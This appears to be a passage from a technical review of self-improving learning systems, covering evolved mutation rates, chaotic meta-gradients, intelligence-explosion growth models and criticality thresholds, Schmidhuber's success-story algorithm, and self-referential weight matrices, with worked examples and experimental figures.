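In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (2008), Clune, Misevic and colleagues tested the loop in Avida, a virtual world of self-replicating programs. They first ran populations at 15 fixed mutation rates for about 15,000 generations, with 50 runs per rate. The best rate was about 4.6 mutations per genome per generation. They then started the rate either far below or above the best value and let it mutate by a log-normal factor.

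The mutation rate ended up far too low whether it started high or low. In populations that started at 10 mutations per genome, the rate fell past the best value. Final fitness, on a base-10 logarithmic scale, averaged 4.61 for populations that started high and 1.23 for those that started low, compared with 14.45 at the best fixed rate.

Most mutations that affect an organism harm it, so a low mutation rate helps immediately, while the benefit of a rare good mutation comes later. When Clune and colleagues put organisms with the best long-term rate in competition with otherwise identical ones that never mutated, the non-mutating organisms drove the others extinct within 40 generations in all 50 runs.

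Clune and colleagues then built simple landscapes in which they controlled the width of the valley between two fitness peaks. Populations evolved close to the best mutation rate when there was no valley or a narrow one, but the rate fell far below it when the valley was wide. They call the decline self-reinforcing, because a lower rate lengthens the wait for a mutant that can cross the valley, which gives lineages with even lower rates more time to take over.

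Competitions on one such landscape tested the role of waiting by pitting a mutation rate of 0.24, the best in the long term, against a rate of 0.06. The lower rate won 24 of 250 competitions when all individuals started on the lower peak, and none when one individual with the higher rate started across the valley. Varying how often the mutation rate itself changed, over four orders of magnitude, affected how quickly the rate fell but not where it ended up.

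The loop could in principle also raise mutation rates. Gerrish and colleagues (2007) predicted that mutation rates can rise until a population dies out, but Clune and colleagues, who cite this prediction, think it assumes a smooth fitness landscape.

Optimization algorithms show a similar split. Kumar, Miikkulainen and Liu (2022), in *Effective Mutation Rate Adaptation through Group Elite Selection*, found that self-adapted mutation rates worked well on relatively smooth test functions but consistently did poorly on rugged ones. They note that a lower limit on the rate may not solve the problem, because a limit high enough for early exploration can be too high for fine adjustments later. Instead, they assign each mutation rate to a group of solutions and judge it by the best change in the group, so a rate that usually does harm but occasionally produces a large gain can survive. This method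 beat the other practical algorithms on almost all the test functions.

*Self-adaptation of Mutation Rates in Non-elitist Populations* (2016) proves that self-adaptation can also be exponentially faster than any fixed mutation rate in some discrete search problems, if the parameter controlling self-adaptation is low enough. The collapse therefore depends on the landscape, the selection method and the mutable rule.

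### Chaos in long learning runs

An engineer can improve a learning rule by calculation instead of leaving it to evolution. The engineer treats a whole training run as one formula, which is called unrolling, and computes the gradient of the result with respect to the rule's parameters to find which way to adjust them. By the chain rule, this gradient contains a product of the Jacobians of all the updates between a change and its effect, so it can explode or vanish just as a deviation can.

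In *Gradients are Not All You Need* (2021), Metz, Freeman and colleagues used a learned optimizer to demonstrate the problem. A learned optimizer is a small neural network that computes the weight updates for another network. They trained the second network to recognize handwritten digits from one fixed batch of images, so the runs had no randomness. They changed the optimizer's parameters slightly in one direction and recorded the average error over the whole run.

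With few updates, the error changed smoothly as the optimizer's parameters changed. With many updates, it still changed smoothly in some ranges, but in others a tiny change in the optimizer gave a very different error. This sensitivity is called chaos. A chaotic system can still saturate, because two runs can separate rapidly without either growing without bound.

The experiment shows that such regions exist, but not that they are common. Many random directions gave flat, well-behaved curves, and Metz and colleagues chose their example from ten candidates because it made the instability easy to see.

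They also measured the gain directly in a simulated walking ant controlled by a neural network. When the controller had ordinary random weights, many eigenvalues of the Jacobian were larger than 1, and both the product of the Jacobians and the gradient grew exponentially. When the same weights were multiplied by 0.01, many eigenvalues were close to 1 and the product hardly grew. The controller stayed fixed during each run, so this test concerns the loop between policy and environment rather than a changing learning rule, but the same mathematics applies to both.

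Metz and colleagues smoothed the jagged error curves by averaging the error over small random changes to the optimizer's parameters. The exact gradients of individual runs still varied enormously at some settings. In such cases, the researchers recommend estimating the slope of the smoothed curve from the errors alone.

Two common remedies, truncation and clipping, limit the gradient but leave the system just as sensitive, unlike the ceiling on a learning rate discussed above. In a further test on the ant, training with the full gradient over 400 steps failed completely. Truncation, which cuts the chain of Jacobians into shorter pieces, worked only for a narrow range of lengths. Clipping, which limits the gradient's size, failed at every setting tried, and a clipped gradient can still point in a useless direction.

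### When ability feeds its own growth

A different kind of loop arises when an agent's ability helps it find further improvements. A simple model treats ability as a single number *I* that grows at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = c\,I^{a}$$

where *c* is a constant and *a* sets how strongly present ability speeds up progress. For *a* other than 1, the solution is

$$I(t) = \left[\,I_0^{\,1-a} + (1-a)\,c\,t\,\right]^{1/(1-a)}$$

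If *a* is below 1, ability keeps growing without limit, but its percentage growth rate falls. If *a* equals 1, growth is exponential, *I*₀*e*^(*ct*). If *a* is above 1, the bracket reaches zero at a finite time and ability becomes infinite. With *c* at 0.1 and an initial ability of 1, the three cases look like this:

| Time | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 1 | *a* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
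| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 19 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

At time 5, an observer with noisy measurements could hardly tell the curves apart.

The model also shows how a small advantage develops when one of two agents starts 1 percent ahead. With *a* at 0.5, the lead shrinks to 0.5 percent by time 20, although the absolute gap doubles from 0.01 to 0.02. With *a* at 1, the lead stays at 1 percent. With *a* at 1.5, it doubles to 2 percent by time 10. The feedback gain of a relative difference therefore crosses 1 at *a* = 1. The leader's ability keeps growing whether *a* is above or below 1, so growing ability alone does not show that the relative difference is growing.

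The equation makes the strong assumptions that one number can represent ability, that the returns on ability follow the same power law at every level, and that improvements take effect immediately. It also keeps *c* constant, so a shortage of computing power, data or time for experiments never slows progress. These assumptions must fail by time 20, when the equation gives an infinite value. If we multiply the right-hand side by (1 − *I*/*K*), where *K* is the highest ability the available resources can support, ability levels off at *K* for every value of *a*.

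### The argument for an intelligence explosion

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any human could design still better machines, and concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) interprets this as a claim about feedback in technological development. The feedback loop could consist of people, AI systems and computing centers, and need not involve one program rewriting its own code.

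*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) points out that the explosion hypothesis assumes improvement can continue without rapidly diminishing returns. Good's premise that each machine can design a better one does not guarantee this. If the first machine has an ability of 1, and successive redesigns add 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, every machine designs a better successor but none reaches 2.

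Yudkowsky made this the central question of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asked what returns a system gets from cognitive reinvestment, which means using its intelligence to obtain faster hardware or better algorithms, which then provide more intelligence to reinvest. He discussed evidence from human evolution, the growth of computing power and the progress of chess programs, and proposed that each side in the debate write down its assumed curve of returns so that others could test it against history. This clarifies what an explosion would require but does not establish the shape of the curve. He had been more definite in 2008. Luuk quotes him as writing that self-improvement, once past criticality, would reach superintelligence within weeks. In the growth equation, this assumes a high *a* and a large enough *c*.

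### Two simulations with opposite assumptions

In *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, Wenyi Wang (2018) simulated a search in which each program proposes the next. His model has a finite set of programs, each of which is a list of probabilities for generating the others. A program's score is the expected number of steps from it to the best program in the set, so the score measures how good the program is at leading to further improvements. The system replaces its current program whenever the new one has a lower score.

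One of Wang's examples has four programs. The third generates each of the four with equal probability, so by itself it would need four attempts on average to generate the best one. The second program generates the best one 75 percent of the time. Switching to the second program whenever the third generates it reduces the average to about 2.7 attempts.

For larger sets, Wang drew the probabilities at random. The expected number of steps grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of programs, so doubling the set added a nearly constant number of steps. In 100 runs with about a million programs, the system always found the best one.

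Wang proved that a consistent score of this kind exists and gave an algorithm to compute it, but the computation takes longer than checking every program for the best one. His result therefore shows that recursive search can be fast when a perfect measure of each program's future usefulness is already available. He left open how to obtain such a measure with little computation and what happens when it is noisy or biased.

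Luuk's simulated search assumes instead that testing a hypothesis takes the same time for every agent, although a more intelligent agent picks promising hypotheses more often. If a weak agent makes the best choice at least 10 percent of the time, a perfect agent can find its next useful hypothesis at most ten times as fast. When each test took 1 unit of time, the perfect agent needed 9.4 units to finish, and when each test took 100 units, it needed 902. The slower setting also had a somewhat different landscape, but test time accounts for most of the gap.

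Luuk derives the limit on speed correctly from his model. But the model includes no way for intelligence to shorten tests, run more of them at once or replace them with calculation, so we cannot use it to estimate how much these would help. Luuk acknowledges that purely digital work allows much faster trial and error than physical experiments do.

### Criticality models

The idea of a threshold for self-improvement predates Good. In the late 1940s, John von Neumann speculated that machines below a critical level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build more complex ones. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) suggest that a language model might cross a similar threshold once it can represent and simulate its own workings well enough to choose useful changes. They present this as a hypothesis and offer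 no numerical scale, so it does not predict growth rates.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derived a numerical threshold for an entire system of AI research, including its human researchers. He measures capability *x* on a logarithmic scale, by how cheaply the system can complete a fixed set of tasks. Two effects compete as *x* rises. Better AI makes research more productive at a rate *g*, after subtracting gains that get lost before they reach the next system. At the same time, further progress gets harder at a rate *h*. Burtsev calls their ratio the recursive reproduction number:

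$$R = \frac{g}{h}$$

Suppose a laboratory gets slightly ahead of its expected path, by an amount ξ. If improvements take effect immediately and the system is progressing at speed *v*, the lead changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\xi}{dt} = v\,(g - h)\,\xi$$

The lead grows if *g* exceeds *h* (*R* is above 1) and fades if *R* is below 1. The speed *v* multiplies both effects, so more money or computing power can speed up research without moving the threshold. Burtsev shows that the same threshold holds when improvements take effect after a delay.

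This result is closely connected to the growth equation. If *g* and *h* are constant and there is no delay, setting *x* to the logarithm of *I* turns Burtsev's model into *dI/dt* = *cI*^*a* with

$$a = 1 + g - h$$

Thus *R* is above 1 exactly when *a* is above 1. Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues (2026) independently derived a closely related threshold in an economic model. The agreement supports the algebra but is not evidence of the actual sizes of *g* and *h*.

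The delay before an improvement feeds back into research limits how fast a lead can grow. The growth rate cannot exceed the natural logarithm of *R* divided by this delay, however fast research becomes. If *R* is 1.5 and the delay is six months, a small lead needs at least ten months to double.

Improvements shared between research groups can make a deviation grow even if it would fade within each group alone. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and each also gains 0.4 from the other's improvements. If both are equally far ahead of their expected paths, the combined factor is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. This is above 1, so both leads grow, just as a policy and its update rule can amplify each other's deviations.

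A period of amplification can also end by itself. Burtsev's main scenarios assume that a given approach to AI has a maximum capability and that progress gets ever harder as the system nears it. If *g* stays limited while *h* rises without bound, *R* must eventually fall below 1. This conclusion depends on the assumed maximum, and Burtsev notes that a scientific breakthrough could raise it and start another period of amplification.

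His scenarios put numbers on the model. He set the maximum capability at 1 and placed artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 0.5 and artificial superintelligence (ASI) at 0.8. He then varied the potential feedback gain, meaning the value *g* would have if no improvements got lost on the way:

| Potential gain | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.00 | 72.00 |
| 0.5 | 21.35 | 52.79 |
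| 3 | 12.90 | 11.83 |
| 6 | 8.40 | 2.69 |
| 15 | 4.50 | 0.45 |

When the potential gain is 0.5, *R* never exceeds 1, but feedback still makes ASI arrive about 22 years earlier. So a system can speed up its own progress considerably without amplifying small leads.

The dates depend on Burtsev's choices. He set the first row to reach AGI after 24 years to match expert surveys, and the 72 years from there to ASI depend on where he placed ASI. Setting ASI at 0.7 instead of 0.8 would shorten that interval to 32 years, even with no feedback. He says the scenarios are not forecasts, and that current evidence is not enough to estimate separately the feedback gain, the share of improvements that survive and the rate at which progress gets harder. Measuring them would require tracking whether each gain in AI research ability makes the next one easier to find, because capability can rise fast on either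 side of the threshold.

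## How can an agent keep only the useful changes to itself?

In Wang's simulation, each program came with a perfectly accurate score for how well it would lead to further improvements. A real agent has only the record of its own rewards. The success-story algorithm, which Schmidhuber and his colleagues developed in the 1990s, uses that record to decide which changes to keep and which to undo.

### The credit problem

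A useful change may bring no reward by itself. Suppose that at time 40 an agent makes its self-modification instruction more likely, which lets it find a better route to its goal at time 70. Its reward rises only after time 70, so if the agent judged each change by the reward that came immediately afterward, it would discard the first. Schmidhuber (1994), in *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies*, describes a harder case, in which two changes help together but each would do harm alone.

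An agent that lives only once can't test a change as a researcher could, by running one copy with the change and another without it. The reward that follows a change also depends on luck, later changes and events in the environment. Schmidhuber and colleagues therefore treat the average reward per unit of time since a change as a single training example for judging it. This average includes reward earned through later changes, so an early change gets credit for what it made possible.

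The clock starts at the beginning of the agent's life and never resets. It keeps running while the agent computes, learns and tests its policy, so a change that improves behavior can still fail if it takes too much computing time. The success-story algorithm lets the agent make a change first and evaluates it later from the evidence, whereas the Gödel machine requires a proof before the change.

### How the algorithm works

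The algorithm keeps a stack, a list that allows additions and removals only at the top. The stack holds tags and saved copies. A tag records a time *t* and the total reward *R*(*t*) the agent had earned by then. A saved copy preserves part of the policy as it was just before the agent changed it. The copies above a tag are enough to undo every change the agent has made since that tag.

From time to time the agent stops for a check, which has four steps:

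1. If the stack holds no tag, add one with the current time and reward, and let the agent continue.
2. Otherwise, calculate the average reward per step since the newest tag and since the tag below it. If there is no tag below it, use the average since the start of the agent's life.
3. If the average since the newest tag is higher, keep all changes, add a new tag and let the agent continue.
4. If it is not higher, restore the saved copies above the newest tag, remove that tag and return to step 1.

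Let *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*_V be the times of the tags that survive a check at time *t*. They satisfy the success-story criterion:

$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_1)}{t-t_1} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_2)}{t-t_2} < \dots < \frac{R(t)-R(t_V)}{t-t_V}$$

The agent has earned reward faster since the first tag than over its whole life, faster still since the second tag, and so on.

The algorithm compares only the two newest tags at a time, but this is enough to ensure that the average reward since each tag is higher than the average since the tag before it. For example, the average since time 70 is higher than the average since time 40 exactly when the agent earned reward faster after time 70 than between times 40 and 70. Each comparison therefore tests whether the agent earned reward faster in one interval than in the one before, and earlier checks have already established this for the older tags.

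A check that comes too early removes a change before its benefits appear. In Schmidhuber and colleagues' self-modifying policy, an instruction called EndSelfMod ends a series of changes. Its argument sets how many rewards the agent must collect before the next check, and IncProb has no effect until then. This lets the agent test changes as a group when they work only in combination. Schmidhuber called this combination of a self-modifying policy and a test of its changes "incremental self-improvement".

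### A worked example

Suppose an agent's stack has one tag from time 40, when its total reward was 2, and another from time 70, when its total was 5. The agent changed its policy after each tag. It runs a check at time 100, when its total reward is 10, and another at time 130, when its total is 11. The table shows the average reward per step at each check.

| Measured from | At time 100 | At time 130 |
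|---|---|---|
| Start of life | 10/100 = 0.100 | 11/130 = 0.085 |
| Time 40 | 8/60 = 0.133 | 9/90 = 0.100 |
| Time 70 | 5/30 = 0.167 | 6/60 = 0.100 |
| Time 100 | – | 1/30 = 0.033 |

At time 100 the averages rise down the column, so both changes survive and the algorithm adds a tag for time 100. At time 130 the average since time 100 (0.033) is lower than the average since time 70 (0.100), so the algorithm removes the newest tag. It then finds that the averages since times 70 and 40 are equal. The criterion requires a strict increase, so the algorithm undoes the change made after time 70. The average since time 40 is still above the lifetime average of 0.085, so the earlier change stays. The algorithm adds a tag for time 130, and the agent continues with the policy it had at time 70.

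The agent would have kept the later change if it had earned one more unit of reward. With a total of 12 at time 130, the average since time 70 would have been 0.117, higher than the average of 0.111 since time 40.

The algorithm restores the agent's earlier policy but does not undo the effects of its actions on the environment. If the agent used up a resource or walked into a dead end under the discarded policy, it continues from there. Schmidhuber accepts this as unavoidable in realistic environments. He suggests that an agent may learn strategies for repairing some of the damage, and that these would pass the algorithm's checks if they proved useful.

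The algorithm also has to undo changes in reverse order. To undo the change made after time 40, it would first have to undo the one made after time 70, even if that one was useful. Some recent coding agents instead keep an archive of earlier versions and can return to any of them.

### What the criterion guarantees

The algorithm removes tags until the inequality holds, so it holds after every check in any environment. By contrast, the standard convergence proofs for Q-learning usually assume that the agent's current observation contains everything relevant to its next choice, and they also assume unlimited data.

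But the guarantee covers only rewards the agent has already received. Keeping a change assumes that what has worked so far will keep working. Schmidhuber and colleagues state that no method can guarantee that reward will rise steadily in every environment or that the agent will find the best policy. They also state that they can't say anything general about how fast their agent improves.

An agent that never changes itself also satisfies the criterion. Giving every instruction a minimum probability rules out this trivial solution, because the agent never stops trying changes. The minimum doesn't help when reward falls no matter what the agent does, because the algorithm then eventually undoes every change, good or bad.

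If the reward rate instead rises steadily for reasons unrelated to the agent, even useless changes pass every check, because the criterion compares the agent's reward with its own past reward and not with what it would have earned without the change. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the agent cannot know whether its reward changed because of an outside event or because of something it did long ago.

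A harmful change can also survive because a later, useful one outweighs it. Schmidhuber replies that this need not be a catastrophe, since reward has risen overall and the agent can still reverse the harmful change through a further self-modification. That is true, but in the meantime the agent receives less reward than it would have with the useful change alone, and the stack doesn't identify which change is harmful.

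### How much could luck explain?

Suppose that none of an agent's changes has any effect, and that its reward varies purely by chance from one interval to the next. At the second check, the first tag survives if the second interval happened to bring reward faster than the first. Ignoring ties, that has a probability of one half. A standard result on random walks extends this to *n* checks. The expected number of earlier tags still on the stack is

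$$\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n$$

After 100 checks the sum is about 4.2, so the agent would have about four useless tags on the stack, each with a record that satisfies the criterion. After a million checks it would have about 13. Luck can therefore account for some of the surviving tags, but useless tags accumulate so slowly that luck would be a poor explanation for hundreds of survivors.

In 1994, Schmidhuber tested a self-modifying policy on two small tasks, each for a billion time steps. In the first, every 1,000 steps the environment gave the agent one point for each of 30 variables that held its own index number, then reset all the variables to zero. In the second, the agent had to cross a 9-by-6 grid with obstacles. For comparison, he also ran the same system with its self-modification instructions disabled.

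| Task | Self-modification disabled | Self-modification enabled |
|---|---|---|
| Average points per payment (maximum 30) | 1.4 | 23.7 by the end |
| Average steps to the goal | 12,637 | 79.7 by the end |

At the end of the runs, the stacks held changes from 132 separate series of self-modifications in the first task and 104 in the second. Chance alone would be expected to leave on the order of 20, even with a check at every one of the billion steps, so reward must have sped up repeatedly for some other reason. Some of the 132 series may not have helped, because a useless change also survives if the agent makes it while other changes are raising the reward.

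The comparison shows that the system learned, but not whether changing its own learning procedure helped, because disabling self-modification stopped all learning. Schmidhuber would have needed to test a version that could modify its ordinary behavior but not the probabilities of its self-modification instructions. He presented the runs as illustrations of how the method works and did not claim to have compared it with other learners.

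The stacks contain direct signs of changes to the self-modification process itself. At one point in the first task, for example, 5 of 167 entries were changes to the probability of a self-modification instruction in one cell, and 8 were changes to the probability of EndSelfMod in various cells. Reward came faster after all of these changes, but as with any other change, they may not have caused the speedup.

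Early changes also tended to become permanent. The algorithm rarely undid any but the 10 most recent useful series of changes, and once a stack had 120 entries, the oldest 100 seemed very safe. They may have been good changes, but their position also protected them, because every later change had to fail before they could be undone.

Progress came in bursts. In the grid task, the agent's shortest trip to the goal was 83 steps after 2.75 million time steps, and it did not improve for more than 5 million time steps. Then the agent broke its record six times within about 2.5 million time steps, reducing the shortest trip to 32 steps. Schmidhuber suspected that the agent had made a discovery that enabled a series of smaller improvements. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but he did not identify the discovery or remove it to see whether the later gains depended on it.

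### The maze experiments

The 1997 maze series is a cleaner test of the algorithm because the same learner ran with and without it. The maze measured 23 by 23 fields and had seven goals at increasing distances from the start. The first goal set contained goals 1 to 4, and each of the three later sets added one more. The agent worked through each set ten times.

The learner was the program-searching one with the fixed update rule, described earlier. Its search method, Levin search, gives each program running time in proportion to its probability. In the second version, the success-story algorithm could undo the rule's changes to the table. Schmidhuber and colleagues measured the total number of steps the agent took while searching, with each version at its own best learning rate:

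| | Without the algorithm | With the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Table reset at each new goal set | 1,670,000 | 1,050,000 |
| Table carried over | 1,820,000 | 873,000 |

Without the algorithm, the learner did worse when it carried its experience over than when it started afresh with each goal set. The algorithm reversed this result by letting the learner discard the parts of its experience that got in its way.

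For example, the table came to favor the solution to goal 5 too strongly. The shortest program for that goal had four instructions, and a program for goal 6 needed a jump in place of the last instruction. As the search for goal 6 went on without reward, the average reward since the latest changes fell, and the algorithm undid those changes until the criterion held again. This made jumps more likely, so the learner found the sixth goal sooner.

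When the table was carried over, 63 changes were still in force at the end of the run, compared with 996 when nothing could be undone. The algorithm also made the choice of learning rate less important. The learner using it solved every task in acceptable time at every rate tried, while a learner that carried the table over without the algorithm succeeded only at low rates.

However, on its last pass through each goal set, the learner with the algorithm needed 9,920 steps in total when it carried the table over and only 6,230 when it started afresh. Schmidhuber and colleagues attribute the extra steps to leftovers from earlier solutions, which helped the learner find an acceptable program quickly but not the shortest one.

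These totals come without a measure of variation between runs. The experiment also kept the update rule fixed throughout, so it is evidence that undoing changes helps, but it does not test whether an agent can improve how it learns.

### A policy that edits its own probabilities

The function-learning experiment used the self-modifying policy with the IncProb instruction. The agent received random numbers *x*, *y* and *z* and had to compute a function of them. It began with *x* + *y*, went on to *x* + *y* − *z*, and then had to raise that result to the second, fourth and eighth power. An answer within 0.0001 of the correct value earned a reward of 1. The environment made harder functions more frequent whenever the agent's rate of reward had increased enough.

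After about 100 million trials, the agent computed the hardest function almost perfectly. Its most probable program consisted of two subtractions, three multiplications that each squared the previous result, and a jump back to the start. The agent had made about 500,000 self-modifications, of which about 200 remained on the stack.

Schmidhuber and colleagues estimate that random search would need about 10¹⁷ trials to find a solution for the hardest function, a billion times as many. But random search does not learn, and in this estimate it gets no help from the easier functions. A fairer comparison would have used a learner with a fixed update rule, such as the one from the maze experiments, on the same sequence of tasks.

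The main evidence that the agent learned how to modify itself is that the frequency of IncProb rose and later fell, which Schmidhuber and colleagues treat as only a vague indication. The fall may have a simpler explanation. The final program occupies the first 21 cells and then jumps back to the start, and most of its entries have probabilities above 0.97, so an agent running this loop would rarely execute IncProb, whether or not it had learned anything about self-modification.

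The early rise is also ambiguous. Because IncProb's feedback gain on its own entry starts above 1, a chance increase can lead to more increases. The success-story algorithm would undo these increases only if reward failed to speed up afterward, but the agent was improving at its task during this period. An experiment that held the frequency of IncProb constant could test whether the increases contributed to that improvement.

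### Keys, doors and rival learners

Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1996), in *Simple principles of metalearning*, applied the method to a much larger problem. Two agents with the same design moved through an environment of 600 by 500 pixels and could see obstacles and a few relevant objects up to 50 pixels ahead. The first agent had to find a key and open a door for the second. The second had to go through, find another key and open another door, which cleared the way to the goal. The agent that touched the goal received a reward of 5, and its partner received 3. Neither agent received a reward for any of the earlier steps.

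At first the agents reached the goal once every 300,000 instruction cycles. Within 130,000 trials, the average trial length over four simulations fell by a factor of 60, to about 5,000 cycles. Several variants of Q-learning could not solve the task.

An agent that learns to open a door before any reward is in sight is a good example of the credit problem, and long-term averages suit this problem. But the agents could also sense the direction of their own key and door and turn toward them with a single instruction, so the designers had supplied part of the solution. As in the earlier tasks, the available comparisons do not distinguish ordinary learning from learning how to self-modify.

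In another experiment, each of three agents was both predator and prey. An agent received a reward of 1 for catching its prey and −1 when its own predator caught it. All three stacks tended to grow. Schmidhuber and colleagues attribute this to the agents losing heavily early on and less later. But one agent's gain in this game is another's loss, so the three cannot all earn more over the same period. Each can still satisfy the criterion because each measures its reward from its own tags, and the agents' tags may date from different periods of low reward. Showing that all three had become better players would require testing them against opponents that do not learn.

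### A comparison with deep reinforcement learning

Schmidhuber's *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* (2011) described the method as "waiting to be re-discovered". *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* (2019) took it up again and compared it with a deep recurrent Q-network (DRQN). A DRQN is a neural network with a memory, and it estimates the value of each action from the agent's recent observations.

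The experiment used 20 new mazes of 13 by 13 fields, ten easy and ten difficult. The agents could sense only whether the four neighboring fields were free, and their only reward was 1 for reaching the goal. After reaching it, they returned to a starting point, either the same one each time or a random one, with no signal that the trial had ended. Each learner had 5 million steps in the easy mazes and 80 million in the difficult ones.

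One learner was a close copy of incremental self-improvement. Others added a neural network for perception and instructions that let the policy decide when to consult the network and when to change it, an ability the paper calls active adaptive perception. In one version, the network was small and the policy adjusted its weights one at a time. In another, the network was a full DRQN, which the policy could follow for a while or ignore. The scores are average reward over the agent's whole life, and an agent that always took the shortest path would score 1.

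| Learner | Easy, fixed start | Easy, random start | Difficult, fixed start | Difficult, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.046 | 0.042 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Incremental self-improvement | 0.313 | 0.284 | 0.023 | 0.021 |
| With a small network | 0.325 | 0.308 | 0.069 | 0.054 |
| DRQN | 0.615 | 0.572 | 0.304 | 0.295 |
| With a DRQN | 0.592 | 0.542 | 0.310 | 0.361 |

In the difficult mazes, incremental self-improvement alone earned only about twice as much reward as random moves, and DRQN earned at least 13 times as much as incremental self-improvement. The self-modifying agent had learned little more than to prefer the direction that most often led toward the goal.

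The comparison counted moves in the maze and ignored computing time, which the original algorithm includes in its averages. On the difficult mazes, most runs of the simpler self-modifying learners took 20 to 60 hours, while DRQN took 40 to 50 days. Comparing them at equal computing time would therefore make the simpler learners look better, though the results do not show by how much.

When the policy could consult a DRQN, it scored about as well as DRQN alone. The apparently large difference in the last column was not statistically significant, because each learner had 20 runs and scores varied widely between runs. The combined agent got stuck less often. With random starts in the difficult mazes, DRQN alone received no reward in 24 percent of the 10,000-step periods, compared with 3 percent for the combined agent, a significant difference. With fixed starts, the figures were 20 and 5 percent,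 and the difference was not significant.

The combined agent escaped dead ends because it did not always follow the network. In the earlier part of its life, it used the network for 70 to 90 percent of its moves near the goal but only 20 to 60 percent in misleading corridors, where the moves the network suggested were poor, as one would hope of an agent that learns when to trust its own perception. However, none of the learners ignored the network at random or on a fixed schedule, so it is unclear how much of the benefit required self-modification.

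Another test added extra copies of the self-modification instructions, which made those instructions more likely to run. With a fixed start, the copies lowered the score for incremental self-improvement alone from 0.362 to 0.313 in the easy mazes and left it at 0.023 in the difficult ones. With random starts, they raised it slightly. Agents with a small network generally scored higher with the copies, so more self-modification seems to help mainly when the agent has something worth modifying.

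The experiment also exposed a weakness in the success-story algorithm. The number of surviving changes was much higher among those made near the end of an agent's life, because they had been checked only a few times. So whenever a run stops, some of the changes still in force are ones the algorithm has not yet had time to reject.

The second weakness comes from judging changes in groups. This lets changes that work only in combination survive, but it also protects useless ones. In one version of the agent, the policy could also add units and connections to its small network. These additions made the network more complex but not clearly better than a network of constant size. *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* suggests that many additions were slightly harmful and survived because they belonged to the same series as more useful changes.

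## Can a network learn to rewrite its own learning rule?

The self-modifying policies of the 1990s changed a few table entries at a time and found useful changes by trial and error. A neural network can change all its weights in one step, and gradient descent can train it in advance to make useful changes. But this training usually requires an outer loop, and designs differ in how much of the learning rule keeps changing after the outer loop stops.

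### How a network can change its own weights

In 1993 Schmidhuber proposed a self-referential weight matrix, which lets a neural network read and change its own weights. A layer of a network multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights. With 100 inputs and 100 outputs, the matrix has 10,000 weights, so the layer has far too few outputs to give every weight a new value at once. Schmidhuber therefore gave each weight an address. Special units output an address in binary code and read or change the weight stored there. Fourteen binary digits are enough to address 10,000 weights, but the network has to change them one by one.

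*A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2022) proposes a version that changes the whole matrix at once. It uses an outer product, which multiplies every number in one list by every number in another, so two lists of 100 numbers produce 10,000 changes. *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* (Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2022) shows that any network that updates all its own variables must use some of them several times, as an outer product does.

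Let *W* be the weight matrix and *x* the input. A tilde marks a list that has passed through the softmax function, which turns any numbers into positive ones that add up to 1. Each step has three parts:

$$(y,\,k,\,q,\,b) = W\tilde x$$
$$\bar v = W\tilde k, \qquad v = W\tilde q$$
$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\,(v-\bar v)\,\tilde k^{\top}$$

The first line produces the layer's ordinary output *y*, along with a key *k*, a query *q* and a number *b*. A sigmoid function converts *b* into a learning rate η between 0 and 1. The second line looks up what the matrix currently returns for the key and for the query. The third line moves the result for the key toward the result for the query.

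Like Q-learning, this update moves an old value part of the way toward a target. But the matrix being updated also determines which value to change, the target and the learning rate.

For a layer with two inputs and one output, *W* has six rows. The two rows that produce the key form a two-by-two block *K*. Suppose

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}2.2&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \tilde x=\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

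and suppose the other rows give a query with a softmax of (0.25, 0.75) and a learning rate of 0.5. The update to *K* then goes as follows:

1. The key is *K* times (0.5, 0.5), or (1.6, 0.5). Its softmax is about (0.75, 0.25).
2. The block returns (1.9, 0.25) for the key and (1.3, 0.75) for the query.
3. The difference is (−0.6, 0.5), and the learning rate halves it to (−0.3, 0.25).
4. The outer product of (−0.3, 0.25) and (0.75, 0.25) gives the change to each entry.

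$$K \leftarrow \begin{pmatrix}2.2&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-0.225&-0.075\\0.188&0.063\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.975&0.925\\0.188&1.063\end{pmatrix}$$

If the same input arrives again, the key's softmax is about (0.70, 0.30) instead of (0.75, 0.25). The network then changes its weights in a different place, so the first update has changed how it makes the second.

Gradient descent trains only the starting values of the matrix *W*. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, *W* changes at every step of an episode and returns to its starting values when the next episode begins, so the network loses any improvement it made to its own learning rule during the episode.

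### Does self-reference help?

Irie and colleagues compared their self-referential matrix with DeltaNet, in which one network writes the weights of another. The second network's weights change during use, but the first network's weights stay fixed after training, so DeltaNet serves as a control with a fixed learning rule. One could add a third network to program the first, and a fourth to program the third, but the top one would always stay fixed. The self-referential matrix replaces this hierarchy with a single network that programs itself.

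The main test used six video games from ProcGen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. Each agent trained on all six games and then played 600 unseen levels of each.

| Learner | Test score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Same network, no weight changes during play | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| DeltaNet | 18.6 | 1.7 |
| Self-referential matrix | 20.0 | 1.8 |
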